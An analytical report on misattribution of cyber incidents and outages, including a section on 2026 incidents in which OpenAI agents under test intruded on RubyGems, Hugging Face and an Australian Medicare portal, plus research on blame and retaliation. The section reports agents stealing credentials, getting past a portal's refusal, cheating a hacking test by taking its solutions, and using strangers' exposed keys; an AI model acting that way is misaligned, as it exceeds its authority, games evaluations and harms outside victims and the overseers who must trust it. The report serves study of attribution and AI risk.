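North Korea was a natural suspect, and the malware contained code resembling tools used by its best-known hacking group, Lazarus. Other researchers found resemblances to Chinese and Russian groups. The organizers confirmed an attack two days later but refused to say who was responsible. Apart from the state of the evidence, they had good reason to be cautious because the Games had brought the two Koreas closer together for the first time in years. Their athletes had marched under one flag, and the North Korean leader's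 sister was among the guests.

On February 24, the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence agencies believed Russia's military spies had carried out the attack and tried to make it look like North Korea's work. Russia had a motive, because the International Olympic Committee had barred its national team over doping. In March, researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, published technical evidence of the forgery. Programs often carry a hidden record of the software used to build them. The record in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one from a Lazarus tool, but it did not fit the rest of the program because someone had copied it there. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six GRU officers with offenses that included this attack.

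The forged record would have persuaded an analyst who stopped after finding it. Kaspersky's researchers detected the forgery by checking the record against the rest of the file, but a government under pressure may not want to take the time to do this. The South Korean organizers lost little by keeping quiet. Had they accused Pyongyang on the second day, they would have wrecked a diplomatic opening over evidence that a third state had planted.

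### Recent outages in which officials excluded an attack

Since 2024, several very large failures have raised the question of a cyberattack, and officials or companies answered it at quite different speeds.

On July 19, 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. About 8.5 million of them crashed, by Microsoft's estimate, and many couldn't restart until someone repaired them by hand. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals postponed appointments, and broadcasters went off the air on several continents. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, and within about six hours of the first crashes its chief executive said publicly that this was not a cyberattack. He could be confident because the crashes had begun when the company released the file and affected only the machines that received it. Governments that had been wondering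 about an attack had little reason to doubt him, since he was accepting the blame for one of the most expensive software errors ever made.

The blackout that cut power across mainland Spain and Portugal shortly after 12:30 p.m. on April 28, 2025, was harder to explain. Trains stopped, mobile networks gradually failed as their batteries ran down, and much of the population had no electricity until the evening or the following morning. Within hours, the president of Andalusia said the signs pointed to a cyberattack, while Portugal's prime minister said he had seen no indication of one. The next day, Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, ruled out an intrusion into its control systems based on a preliminary analysis. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez nevertheless kept every hypothesis open, and a National Court judge began an inquiry into possible sabotage.

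The Spanish government published its findings on June 17, seven weeks after the blackout. It found no evidence of a cyberattack, consistent with the early conclusion of the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. Voltage had risen too high, the power plants that should have held it down did not do enough, and others disconnected to protect themselves, which pushed the voltage higher still. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, also traced the collapse to a cascade of excess voltage. Red Eléctrica could rule out an attack on its own control room within a day, but the grid also includes many plants owned by other companies, and the government had to examine their systems before it could rule out interference there. Outsiders also had good reason to want a second opinion, because an operator suspected of managing voltage badly has an interest in what an investigation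 concludes.

On September 26, 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at a government data center in Daejeon, South Korea, while workers were moving batteries away from the servers. The government lost or shut down 647 online systems, including postal banking and mobile identity cards, and the fire destroyed a store of civil servants' files that had no backup. If the same systems had gone down without a fire, officials would have had strong reason to suspect North Korea. But people had seen the battery ignite and could explain the outage the same evening, and the police investigated the workers and their supervisors for negligence.

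AWS's oldest and busiest region, in northern Virginia, failed on October 20, 2025, disrupting banks, games, messaging apps and government sites around the world for much of the day. A suspicious analyst might have linked the outage to China, whose state security ministry had accused the American National Security Agency a day earlier of hacking the center that keeps China's official time. AWS reported a probable cause a little over two hours into the outage. One of its databases had lost its entry in the directory of network addresses, so other programs could no longer find it. A few days later, the company explained that two copies of an automated program had tried to update the entry at nearly the same time and together left it blank.

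AWS, like CrowdStrike, could find the cause quickly because it owned the failed part and had a record of every change to it. A host government depends on the company for this evidence, at least at first. AWS's explanation, like CrowdStrike's, was believable because it embarrassed the company. If a provider blamed a foreign state for its own outage, the claim would deserve more scrutiny, since an attack by a powerful enemy is easier to explain to customers than a badly written program.

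### The cases side by side

| Case | First suspicion | What followed from the suspicion | Cause | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Sunrise, 1998 | Iraq | Round-the-clock defense and a criminal investigation | Two Californian teenagers and an Israeli mentor | About a week to "probably hackers", 25 days to the warrants |
| Illinois water pump, 2011 | An intruder in Russia | A state intelligence report and a federal inspection | A worn-out pump and a contractor on vacation | 13 days |
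| TV5Monde, 2015 | Supporters of the Islamic State | An anti-terrorism inquiry | Russian military intelligence | About two months, and ten years to a formal French finding |
| Dyn, 2016 | Russia, according to some officials | No public accusation of a state | A minor and others attacking a gaming network | Four days to a preliminary finding, over four years to a guilty plea |
| Burlington Electric, 2016 | Russia | A governor's accusation against Putin | An alert set off by email traffic | Hours for the grid claim, three days for the Russian link |
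| Olympic Destroyer, 2018 | North Korea, among others | No official accusation by the organizers | Russian military intelligence | About two weeks to the first report, over two years to charges |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | A cyberattack by persons unknown | Brief alarm | A faulty update | About six hours |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | A cyberattack by persons unknown | A judicial inquiry | Excess voltage | One day for the operator, seven weeks for the government |
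| Daejeon fire, 2025 | Little suspicion of an attack | A negligence inquiry | A battery fire | The same evening |
| AWS, 2025 | Little official suspicion of an attack | Repairs | A software fault | A little over two hours to a probable cause |

The host did not strike back at the wrong party in any of these cases. That is only mildly reassuring, because most of the wrong suspicions concerned incidents that did little lasting damage, and the victims were usually powerful countries with good investigators. None of the ten cases resembles the loss of several operators' data centers while two hostile states are close to war. Solar Sunrise comes closest, but the intruders in that case hadn't broken anything.

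People remember these cases because the first story was wrong or the outage was enormous. Correct suspicions are less memorable. When hackers cut off electricity to part of Ukraine in December 2015, Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days, and the 2020 American charges against the six GRU officers covered that attack too. The Gulf states were also right about the Iranian drones in March 2026. It would be easy to collect cases in which governments suspected the right state at once, but that collection would be just as misleading about how often they do.

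Some mistakes are also missing because nobody ever found them. If a government blamed its rival for an accident and ended the investigation, the incident now looks like a correct attribution. The table therefore can't be used to estimate how often hosts accuse the wrong party. For that, a researcher would have to start with every serious outage in a given period, record whom officials suspected on the first day, and compare those suspicions with independently established causes.

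## When the unrecognized attacker is an AI agent

Between May and July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, intruded on a public library of code, a company that hosts AI models, and an Australian government website. OpenAI was training and testing the agents, and nobody had told them to attack these targets. They acted outside the company's authority and control, which makes them rogue AI systems. The victims had to make sense of what they saw without knowing any of this, and two of the three waited months for the explanation.

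### The RubyGems flood

Ruby programmers share bundles of code, called packages, through RubyGems. On May 11, the security company Mend.io noticed more than 120 new packages behaving oddly, some of them contacting British government websites. Within a day, according to Mend.io's *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, thousands of new accounts had uploaded tens of thousands more. RubyGems stopped accepting new users for four days.

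Analysts could see what the packages did but not their purpose. Edwards (2026), in *GemStuffer Campaign Abuses RubyGems as Exfiltration Channel Targeting UK Local Government*, a report for the security company Socket, found that they copied meeting calendars, agendas and committee pages from three London boroughs and stored the copies inside new packages. Most of this material was already public. Edwards offered four explanations, the last of which was close to the truth: spam, a trial run of a self-spreading program, a deliberate test of how easily someone could abuse such a library, or an automated scraper (a program that copies web pages) using RubyGems for storage.

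Much of the same analysis, however, describes a capable human. Edwards read one detail of the code as a sign of "confident, experienced Ruby authorship" and another as the work of someone who had tried the technique before. The code used three access keys, which Edwards took for a precaution in case RubyGems canceled one. The attacker might even be trying to demonstrate an ability to attack government systems. Mend.io considered reconnaissance, preparation for a later campaign and misdirection as explanations without choosing among them, but it thought the consistent targets ruled out an opportunistic crime and wrote that "someone planned this."

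These were sensible conclusions about a person, since few people would go to so much trouble for a council's calendar without a larger purpose.

In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, published on September 11, four months after the flood, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) blamed a swarm of OpenAI's agents. They had no access to OpenAI's records, so they worked from the packages. A detection program classified the samples they tested as entirely AI-written, and hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names. They counted just over 2,000 packages on May 11 and 12, far fewer than Mend.io had reported, and found that the first had appeared on May 5.

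The packages also resembled the work of agents that had taken over a German-language wiki, and OpenAI had already acknowledged those agents as its own. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, the two groups had accessed 49 of the same files. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (2026), a post about the researchers' report, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison said he thought the similarity to the wiki agents was the most convincing evidence.

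OpenAI confirmed the finding the same day. A spokesperson said its agents had used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information" (quoted in Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey, *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*). The company told the *Wall Street Journal* that the agents should not have had web access and had turned RubyGems into a makeshift browser (Deutscher, 2026, *Researchers link another hacking campaign to OpenAI agents*). "Benign" is a fair word for the tasks, but the agents also tried to steal other users' access keys. RubyGems found no evidence that any attempt had succeeded, though the researchers couldn't rule it out.

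The letters "oai" had been visible since May 8, but accusing OpenAI because of them would have been rash. Anyone can put three letters in a package name, and the forgers of Olympic Destroyer had gone to much more trouble to implicate North Korea. The name became good evidence once the researchers could compare the packages with another incident whose author was known, though it was OpenAI's confirmation that settled the matter. Other traces in the code were misleading. Willison quotes a comment in which an agent described its own program as a "malicious crawler", and an analyst reading it in May could easily have taken it for a human attacker's private joke or admission.

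### Hugging Face and the worried customer

From July 11 to 13, AI agents broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for AI developers. They took passwords and other credentials and copied some private data. When the company announced the intrusion on July 16, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) already identified the attacker as an autonomous AI agent system. The system had carried out many thousands of actions from a swarm of short-lived computing environments. The company found no tampering with the public models and data on its site.

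Hugging Face's investigators used AI to go through a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. They first tried commercial models, but the safeguards on these blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so the company ran an open-weight model, which anybody can download, on its own machines. The investigators still didn't know which model had driven the attack. It could have been an open-weight model or a commercial one whose safeguards someone had defeated. They also didn't know who was behind it, since both criminals and states can use AI agents as tools. The company reported the attack to law enforcement.

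OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, and after reading the announcement it asked on July 17 whether the intruder had affected its own data, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. On July 19, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged strange activity by test agents on its internal network, but nobody at first connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because an attacker had stolen them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI machine and the same outside storage account.

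OpenAI had spent three days asking, as a concerned customer, about an attack that its own agents had carried out. It published the finding on July 21. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it wasn't clear whether his company would withdraw its police complaint.

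The alert that led to the discovery concerned actions that agents had taken against OpenAI's own systems, which the technical report treats as separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Without those actions, OpenAI might have taken longer to recognize its agents in Hugging Face's account of the attack.

OpenAI had handled earlier warning signs as a local problem, even though it had its own records to search. On June 27, a monitoring tool picked up suspicious activity, and staff traced it to the agents but advised that there was no need to stop the test. On July 4, the agents used an internal software service so heavily that it became unavailable. Investigators found an unauthorized user account and other signs of an intruder, took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. Testing resumed on July 7. The report says that the people in charge of responding to incidents did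 not at the time grasp the significance of the agents' communications with each other.

The agents were not acting out of hostility toward Hugging Face. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a reconstruction in which the company concluded that they were trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability by stealing the solutions. The independent investigators at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, listed several reasons for the attack, including finding the solutions to specific tasks and obtaining credentials and infrastructure that agents could share.

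### The Medicare statistics portal

On June 18, a statistics website run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, refused some information to an OpenAI agent that was researching public spending on medicine. The agent found a way around the refusal and opened files that weren't public, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI said that the files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it found no evidence the agent had seen patient records. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that the agent also wrote files onto an internal server.

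The Australian government did not know about the intrusion until OpenAI reported it on September 10, 84 days after it happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the matter public about two weeks later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he complained about the delay to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had failed to detect the intruder. OpenAI said it had learned of the intrusion in August, during a review of its agents' activity prompted partly by the Hugging Face attack, so it had known for between 10 and 40 days before it told the Australians.

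No one was wrongly blamed in this case because there was no search for a culprit. If a technician had found the traces in July, they would have shown that an unknown visitor had asked for restricted information, got past the refusal, read the names of internal files and left its own files behind. A security agency might reasonably have suspected espionage or an attempt to secure access for later use. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, was eventually able to call the impact relatively minor, partly because he knew by then what the visitor was and what it had been trying to do.

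### Whom the victims suspected

| Incident | When the victim noticed | How the victim learned the cause | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | May 11 | Outside researchers published their findings on September 11 | 123 days from the flood |
| Medicare portal | Not before OpenAI's notice | OpenAI told the government on September 10 | 84 days |
| Hugging Face | Within days | The two companies matched their evidence on July 20 | 9 days from July 11 |

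The victims' statements and the press reports on these incidents don't mention any official who suspected a foreign state. Officials may have had suspicions that never reached the press. The defenders of RubyGems wrote as if they faced unknown human attackers, and Hugging Face suspected an AI system without knowing whose it was.

Suspecting a state would not have been absurd in the RubyGems case. Someone appeared to be probing British government sites skillfully and in an organized way, and Mend.io mentioned reconnaissance. But no crisis pointed to a particular country, as the confrontation with Iraq had during Solar Sunrise. The information was also public, and the damage consisted mostly of junk packages and a pause in new registrations. If the same packages had appeared in a week when Britain was expecting an attack, some analysts would probably have suspected a particular country.

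Hugging Face, which had announced the attack within days, was the quickest to learn who was responsible. Because of that announcement, OpenAI knew whom to call and what to compare when it found the stolen credentials. RubyGems had also been open about its troubles, but that didn't help for four months. Infosecurity Magazine reported the researchers' understanding that OpenAI never told RubyGems it was responsible. Willison saw two possibilities, both bad: either OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own logs after the Hugging Face affair, or it knew and chose not to say so. Both would have the same effect for a host state, because the party with the best evidence is silent.

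### How agents mislead investigators

Investigators who don't know who carried out an intrusion often ask who had a motive. This works fairly well for people, who seldom spend days on an intrusion for no reason. An AI agent may also pursue a goal with great persistence, but the goal can be trivial. The agent that got around the Medicare portal's refusal was looking for a figure about health spending. An investigator could correctly infer from its conduct that it had a purpose, but would be wrong to assume the purpose was political.

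Skill is a misleading clue for a related reason. Investigators could once assume that expert work required expensive training, and therefore an organization that could pay for it. But an AI system can write expert code for a task that no expert would have bothered with. Expert code is therefore now weaker evidence against a state, even if states behave exactly as they did before.

An example with invented numbers shows how much rogue AI agents could affect attribution. Suppose there are 1,000 human intrusions into government websites. Criminals carry out 700, individuals acting alone 220 and foreign states 80. An intrusion looks skilled and persistent, with no demand for money, in 2 percent of the criminal cases, 5 percent of the individual cases and half of the state cases. That makes 14, 11 and 40 intrusions, or 65 in all, so an analyst who sees this pattern can be about 62 percent confident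 that a state is responsible. If rogue AI agents carry out another 20 intrusions, half of which look the same, the probability of a state falls to 53 percent. If they carry out 200, it falls to 24 percent, though an analyst relying on experience from before AI agents existed would still estimate 62 percent.

An agent's targets can look deliberately chosen when they follow from the question it was given. Mend.io and Edwards both saw that the packages kept returning to British local government, which seemed to show an interest in Britain, but an agent asked about London councils will visit their websites. If a developer gives many agents similar questions, dozens of them may visit the same few websites on the same day, and a defender will see what looks like a coordinated campaign. The agents are coordinated in the sense that they have a common source and may exchange information, but that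 source is a list of exercises, and the defender sees only the part that concerns its own country. In Australia, OpenAI's review identified activity involving several government websites and services. Marles said that the agents' visits to three other sites appeared entirely normal, but an official who had noticed all four before hearing from OpenAI might have wondered whether there was a pattern.

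Agents also use other people's accounts. In an update to its first statement on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four outside services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data. Spies route their work through strangers' accounts to hide. OpenAI's agents used the accounts because they offered something the agents needed, but an investigator following the trail would still arrive at an innocent stranger.

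Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, gives a milder example. Agents that appear to be OpenAI's found other people's access keys on the open web and used them to pull public data from a crime-statistics site run by the FBI. The site's records would have shown requests from the keys' owners, who had only failed to keep them secure. If one of those owners had lived in Moscow or Tehran, the records could have wrongly suggested Russian or Iranian involvement, producing the effect of a false flag without anyone planting evidence.

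The owner of a rogue agent may not know that it has done anything. A criminal gang knows whom it attacked, and a state that ran an operation can decide whether to admit it. On July 17, OpenAI could have denied in good faith any part in the attack on Hugging Face and been wrong. A government would be in a worse position if the agent belonged to a company in its capital. It might ask the company, receive an honest denial and pass it on to the host state. If the host later found evidence that the machines were in that capital, it would have good reason to think the government had lied.

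AI agents can be careless about hiding, leaving investigators more evidence than a competent spy would. OpenAI's agents put their developer's initials into package names and left long records of what they had done. Hugging Face recognized within days that its attacker was an AI, partly because it took so many actions.

### The rogue AI excuse

Once governments know that an AI agent can attack a foreign computer without orders, a state that ordered such an attack can claim that the agent acted on its own.

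Governments accused of an attack have usually denied any link to the attacker, for example by blaming criminals or patriotic volunteers. A government that blames an AI agent could admit that the machines were on its territory, and even that the agent belonged to one of its own ministries, and deny only that anyone intended the result. Engineers in the host state can't easily disprove this, because the agent's instructions are in the attacker's own records. The excuse might also suit a host that would prefer not to retaliate, since it lets both governments treat the attack as an embarrassing accident. But accepting it too readily invites a second attack, and a host that never accepts it will eventually punish somebody for a real accident.

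The pattern of damage offers some help in telling a runaway AI agent from a state attack disguised as one. OpenAI's agents left traces in places with no apparent strategic value. Nolan reports that agents on the open web, apparently OpenAI's, made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher and requested a single page of Vanderbilt University's news site tens of thousands of times. Those taking the hacking test disabled one of OpenAI's own internal services. A state could imitate this pattern, but it would have to spend effort on pointless targets and perhaps damage its own systems, and each extra target would be another place where it could make a mistake. If a supposed runaway system had struck only the host's military logistics, at a moment convenient for its government, the excuse would be hard to believe. This test isn't reliable, because an accident could also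 be narrowly focused, for example if an agent escaped while its developer was testing it only on logistics software.

Describing an attack as the work of a runaway AI system can be accurate and still excuse the developer too much. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objected to the description of the Hugging Face attack as an AI acting on its own, which he thought took some pressure off OpenAI. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026). In the same article, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, emphasized that the system had done the hack "all by itself, as far as we can tell". Both can be right, because as far as anyone knows, nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, but people there did choose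 to run a hacking test with reduced safeguards.

A state could exploit the gap between those two choices. It might give an agent broad powers and a vague aim, such as finding weaknesses in the rival's hospitals, and then say truthfully that it never ordered the shutdown that followed. It would still be responsible for a reckless act, which is less serious than a deliberate attack but much more serious than an accident. The three incidents of 2026 don't show how a host would handle such a claim. OpenAI had no evident reason to harm any of the victims, and Hugging Face, which could check the company's account of its motives against its own evidence, accepted it.

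### How much the incidents say about a blackout

No critical data center went down in any of these cases. Edwards quotes Ruby Central, the organization behind RubyGems, as saying that existing accounts, packages and installations were unaffected. The Medicare portal held statistics and was separate from the system that handles patients' claims. The clearest outage, at OpenAI on July 4, involved an internal service and, according to the company, did not affect customers. Agents competing for a test result had used the service so heavily that it stopped working. An agent could in principle do the same to a more important system, but larger systems usually have more protection against overload, and these incidents don't show how likely such an outage is.

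The small stakes also limit what the incident shows about the victims' judgment. The RubyGems team could leave the attacker's identity open because it only had to block the accounts and delete the packages. A government whose payment systems are down is under much more pressure to name an attacker.

The truth came out in all three cases because a developer had records and was willing to confirm what they showed. Other victims may not have that help. Hugging Face had to consider that its attacker was running on an open-weight model, and if a small firm or a hobbyist had launched such an agent from rented machines, there might have been no logs to check and no company to contact. A developer in a rival state might refuse to share its records, or its government might forbid it to. All three victims were also in countries on good terms with the United States, where OpenAI is based. Albanese was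 angry, but he could complain directly to Altman, and nobody had to wonder whether Washington had ordered an attack on Australia's health statistics.

It is also unknown how many intrusions by AI agents remain unexplained. Outside researchers found the activity on the dozen other websites that Nolan describes, as they had found the German wiki and the cause of the RubyGems flood. Some of those discoveries depended on lucky traces such as the initials in the package names. A security team may have a file on an unidentified intruder that was really an agent looking for a statistic, and if the team has blamed a rival state, nobody is likely to reopen the file. OpenAI isn't the only developer with such cases. Bueno Rebolledo and colleagues report that by September 2026 another American developer, Anthropic, had disclosed four in which AI models hacked outside systems during testing. An analyst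 who wants a base rate for AI agents therefore has a short list of confirmed cases and no way of knowing how many are missing from it.

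## Whom people blame when the attacker is unknown

Few researchers have studied how a cabinet would reason if its data centers failed during a quarrel with a rival state. Its position would be very different from that of the victims of OpenAI's agents. The closest evidence comes from one set of crisis exercises with American officials and analysts, and from surveys in which ordinary people judge imaginary attacks. They suggest that people readily suspect a known enemy but become less willing to punish it when they hear that the evidence is uncertain.

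### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND, an American policy research organization, ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe each run as a two-hour meeting of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. A facilitator played the national security adviser. The other 11 to 14 players heard an expert briefing and had to recommend a response.

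In the first half, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power control systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country, and a fictional intelligence assessment reported similar attacks around the world. The organizers did not reveal who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own. The agents were spreading through the world's computer systems and taking over factories, and their goals were unknown.

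All four groups discussed who was most likely responsible. RAND's analysts drew up a list of key issues from notes on the discussions, and the first was "Who, Exactly, Did This? Was There Any PRC [People's Republic of China] Involvement?" China remained part of the discussion, although the reports of similar attacks worldwide might have counted against a Chinese plot aimed at the United States.

Nearly everything else the players wanted to do depended on who was responsible. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would also prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they thought the United States would have to work with China quickly to lock down networks before the agent spread. They thought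 these responses were incompatible, because Washington could hardly rush forces to the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing for close cooperation. In the game the truth came out after a week, when a cabinet that had been preparing for war with China would have needed its help.

The players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive action. This makes the early hours of an outage more dangerous, because officials who don't know the cause can't know whether more failures are coming. The players worried that even if China was innocent, it or another state might exploit the confusion, and they asked for ways to deter that. They also looked for interim measures, which they called "no-regret" responses.

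Four runs are too few to establish how officials generally behave, and the setting was American throughout. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Only the fourth group consisted entirely of officials. The organizers also made small changes to the scenario between runs. The players had help thinking of suspects, since RAND's outline of the first half mentions "implicated state actors" and the possible need to contain AI agents, and the exercise belonged to a series about advanced AI. A real cabinet would probably be slower to think of a rogue agent. It would also have to consider whether there had been an attack at all, which the players knew from the start. Nobody asked the players to put a probability on each culprit, so the exercise doesn't show how strongly they suspected China.

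### How a reputation affects the verdict

Experiments can measure suspicion more precisely, though on simpler cases. In *Sound the alarm! Updating beliefs and degradative cyber operations* (2019), Miguel Alberto Gomez, a political scientist then at ETH Zurich, tested whether people blame a state for a cyber operation because of its past behavior. He recruited participants through Prolific, an online service that finds people for research, and gave them a fictional case loosely based on the dispute between China and several Southeast Asian states. He told them how often states are behind cyber operations in general and how accurately investigators can identify the culprit in a single case, then asked them how likely it was that the suspected state was responsible.

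Gomez notes that someone who combined the two figures correctly would have given an answer below 14.3 percent. An example with invented figures shows how the answer can be so low. Suppose states cause 40 of every 1,000 incidents, and investigators are right 80 percent of the time. They will correctly identify 32 of the 40 state operations, and will wrongly blame a state for 192 of the other 960 incidents. Only 32 of their 224 accusations, or 14.3 percent, are correct, because state operations are so rare that false accusations outnumber true ones.

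In a blog post of the same title, Gomez explains that participants used the information they had but gave some of it too much weight. They were more likely to blame a state with a history of belligerence, and to overestimate its guilt despite information to the contrary. The order of the information also mattered. Participants who heard about the accuracy of attribution first gave a probability noticeably higher than the general rate. During an outage, officials are likely to hear first about the quarrel with the rival state and perhaps about an internet address in its territory. They will probably hear how rarely states cause outages only later, if at all, after the minister has formed a view.

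A state's record is legitimate evidence, so participants in the experiments were right to consider it. Their error was discounting evidence that contradicted it. Gomez recruited his participants online, which he considers acceptable because political leaders are hard to get into experiments. But leaders know more and have more at stake than people answering an online questionnaire.

Gomez (2020), in *Bias and Misperception in Cyberspace*, uses the term *enemy image* for a settled belief that a certain actor always behaves in bad faith. Repeated threats and aggression build up this belief, and events seldom contradict it strongly enough to change it. He therefore doubts that better forensic techniques alone will correct a mistaken suspicion. He thinks investigators usually have plenty of information, but it is ambiguous, and a person sure of the enemy's malice can fit most of it to that belief.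 He also warns that enemy images make leaders susceptible to false flags, since the forger only has to supply what they already expect. His example is the disguised attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics, which people initially assumed was North Korea's work because of tensions on the Korean peninsula.

Most of this research uses American participants, but the rest suggests that people in different countries reason differently. Gomez describes war games that he and Christopher Whyte ran with players from the United States, Taiwan and the Philippines. The Americans compared a state from which hackers operate to one that hosts a terrorist group, and thought it had a duty to deal with them. The Taiwanese and Filipino players considered more than the location given by the technical evidence. By the Americans' reasoning, a rival government would be answerable for an attack that an AI agent launched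 from a company's servers in its capital, even if nobody in the government had known. Surveys by Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen in the United States, Russia and Israel also found that responses to cyber incidents differed between countries. Surveys of Americans are therefore not a safe basis for predicting what a cabinet in Delhi or Seoul would conclude.

### Anger and the view from outside

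People also judge differently when their own country is the victim. In December 2019, for *Can you have it both ways?* (2024), Pischedda, Cheon and Moller gave 402 people a story about a major terrorist attack, choosing at random whether it had struck the reader's own country or another one. In the key version, nobody had claimed the attack, but intelligence agencies and the media thought a foreign armed group, invented for the study, was probably responsible. Readers whose own country was the victim were more likely to name the culprit with confidence, although everyone had the same evidence. A statistical analysis indicated that anger accounted for part of the difference.

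Pischedda and colleagues' explanation is that anger makes people feel certain and want someone to blame. People who feel certain see no reason to look for more information and tend to dismiss whatever doesn't fit. The researchers suggest that angry people may also be too quick to reject the possibility of an accident, but their experiment didn't test this because the attack in the story was clearly deliberate. The experiment also concerned terrorism, and a failed payment system may not make people nearly as angry as a bombing.

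Deaths seem to matter a great deal. *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments in the United States, Britain and Israel in which only lethal cyberattacks led to strong calls for military strikes. Anger again linked the attack to the wish to retaliate. An outage that closes shops for a day might only annoy most people, but reports that patients had died in hospitals without working computers could quickly make them angry.

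If anger does affect judgment in this way, a host and its allies could disagree even after sharing all their intelligence. The host might then mistake its allies' doubts for cowardice, when the allies are simply less angry and their doubts are worth hearing. But outsiders can also share a host's suspicion. After a cyberattack on Montenegro in 2022, many people blamed Russia, which had reportedly put the country on a list of enemy states for joining European sanctions. France and the United States sent specialists, whose help was useful whoever was responsible. According to IGCC, a University of California research institute, Russia may not have carried out the attack.

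### From suspicion to retaliation

Suspecting a state and wanting to punish it are separate judgments, and the best data are on punishment. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (Jardine, Porter and Shandler, 2024) asked 2,025 Americans to choose between two scenarios at a time. In a typical question, intelligence agencies were 70 percent certain that China had attacked the United States in one scenario, and 40 percent certain that Britain had in the other. The scenarios also differed in the proposed retaliation and the risk of escalation. The researchers used many such choices to estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

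Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) found that public support for retaliation fell as certainty about the attacker fell. It put the threshold for support at about 60 percent certainty, though this varied with the suspect. People leaned more toward retaliation when agencies were 50 percent sure that China was responsible than when they were 50 percent sure that England was. Whether the suspect was an ally or a rival mattered more to Republicans than to Democrats.

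Respondents could prefer punishing China at the same level of certainty without misjudging who did it. Some may have thought that an enemy needs deterring, whereas an ally could be trusted to apologize and pay for the damage. Others may have raised the 50 percent in their own minds because China seemed a more likely attacker. That would count China's record twice if the agencies had already considered it, which respondents would have had to assume.

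If the public supported retaliation at a threshold of 60 percent and the agencies' figures were accurate, the accused would be innocent in four out of ten cases at exactly that threshold. In the earlier invented example of three failed operators, the probability that the rival was responsible was 31 percent in a quiet year and about 70 percent in a crisis, so the analysts' starting assumption alone would have moved the public from opposing retaliation to supporting it.

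Other studies agree that doubt encourages restraint. In their preprint *Pick Your Poison*, Jardine and Porter found that uncertainty about the attacker reduces support for the more severe kinds of retaliation, and concluded that it helps limit escalation. *Responding to uncertainty* argues that an attack's covertness, meaning how certainly and how soon the victim can identify the attacker, affects escalation more than the kind of weapon or the amount of damage. A government that announces a culprit with more confidence than its evidence justifies would remove this restraint.

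The amount of damage still affects public reactions. *Ladder theory part II* (The World, 2022) describes research in which the political scientists Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave asked how Americans would respond to cyberattacks of different severity. Attacks that killed large numbers of people drew the harshest answers, but so did attacks that caused billions of dollars in economic damage. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Shandler and colleagues that only lethal attacks produce strong calls for military strikes. The two teams asked different people different questions, so both may be right about what they measured. The disagreement matters for data centers because a long failure of several sites could easily cost billions of dollars without killing anyone.

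Leal and Musgrave also ran two survey experiments for *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* (2022), varying who endorsed a claim about the culprit behind a cyberattack. Democrats and Republicans disagreed about the threat from Russia, but both responded much more favorably to independent experts than to the intelligence agencies. Some of the disagreement seemed tactical, since Democrats appeared to answer strategically when the question involved backing a proposal by then-President Donald Trump. Outside experts could therefore help a government calm suspicion of a rival, but an independent company that named the wrong state might do more harm than an official who made the same mistake.

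### Seeing a purpose in an accident

The experiments on attribution and retaliation begin with an attack, but in an actual outage people must first decide whether there was one, and they often get this wrong. Georgia Tech cites a Florida water plant where news reports described an employee's mistake as a major cyberattack. A worn-out pump in Illinois was similarly mistaken for a Russian intrusion in 2011.

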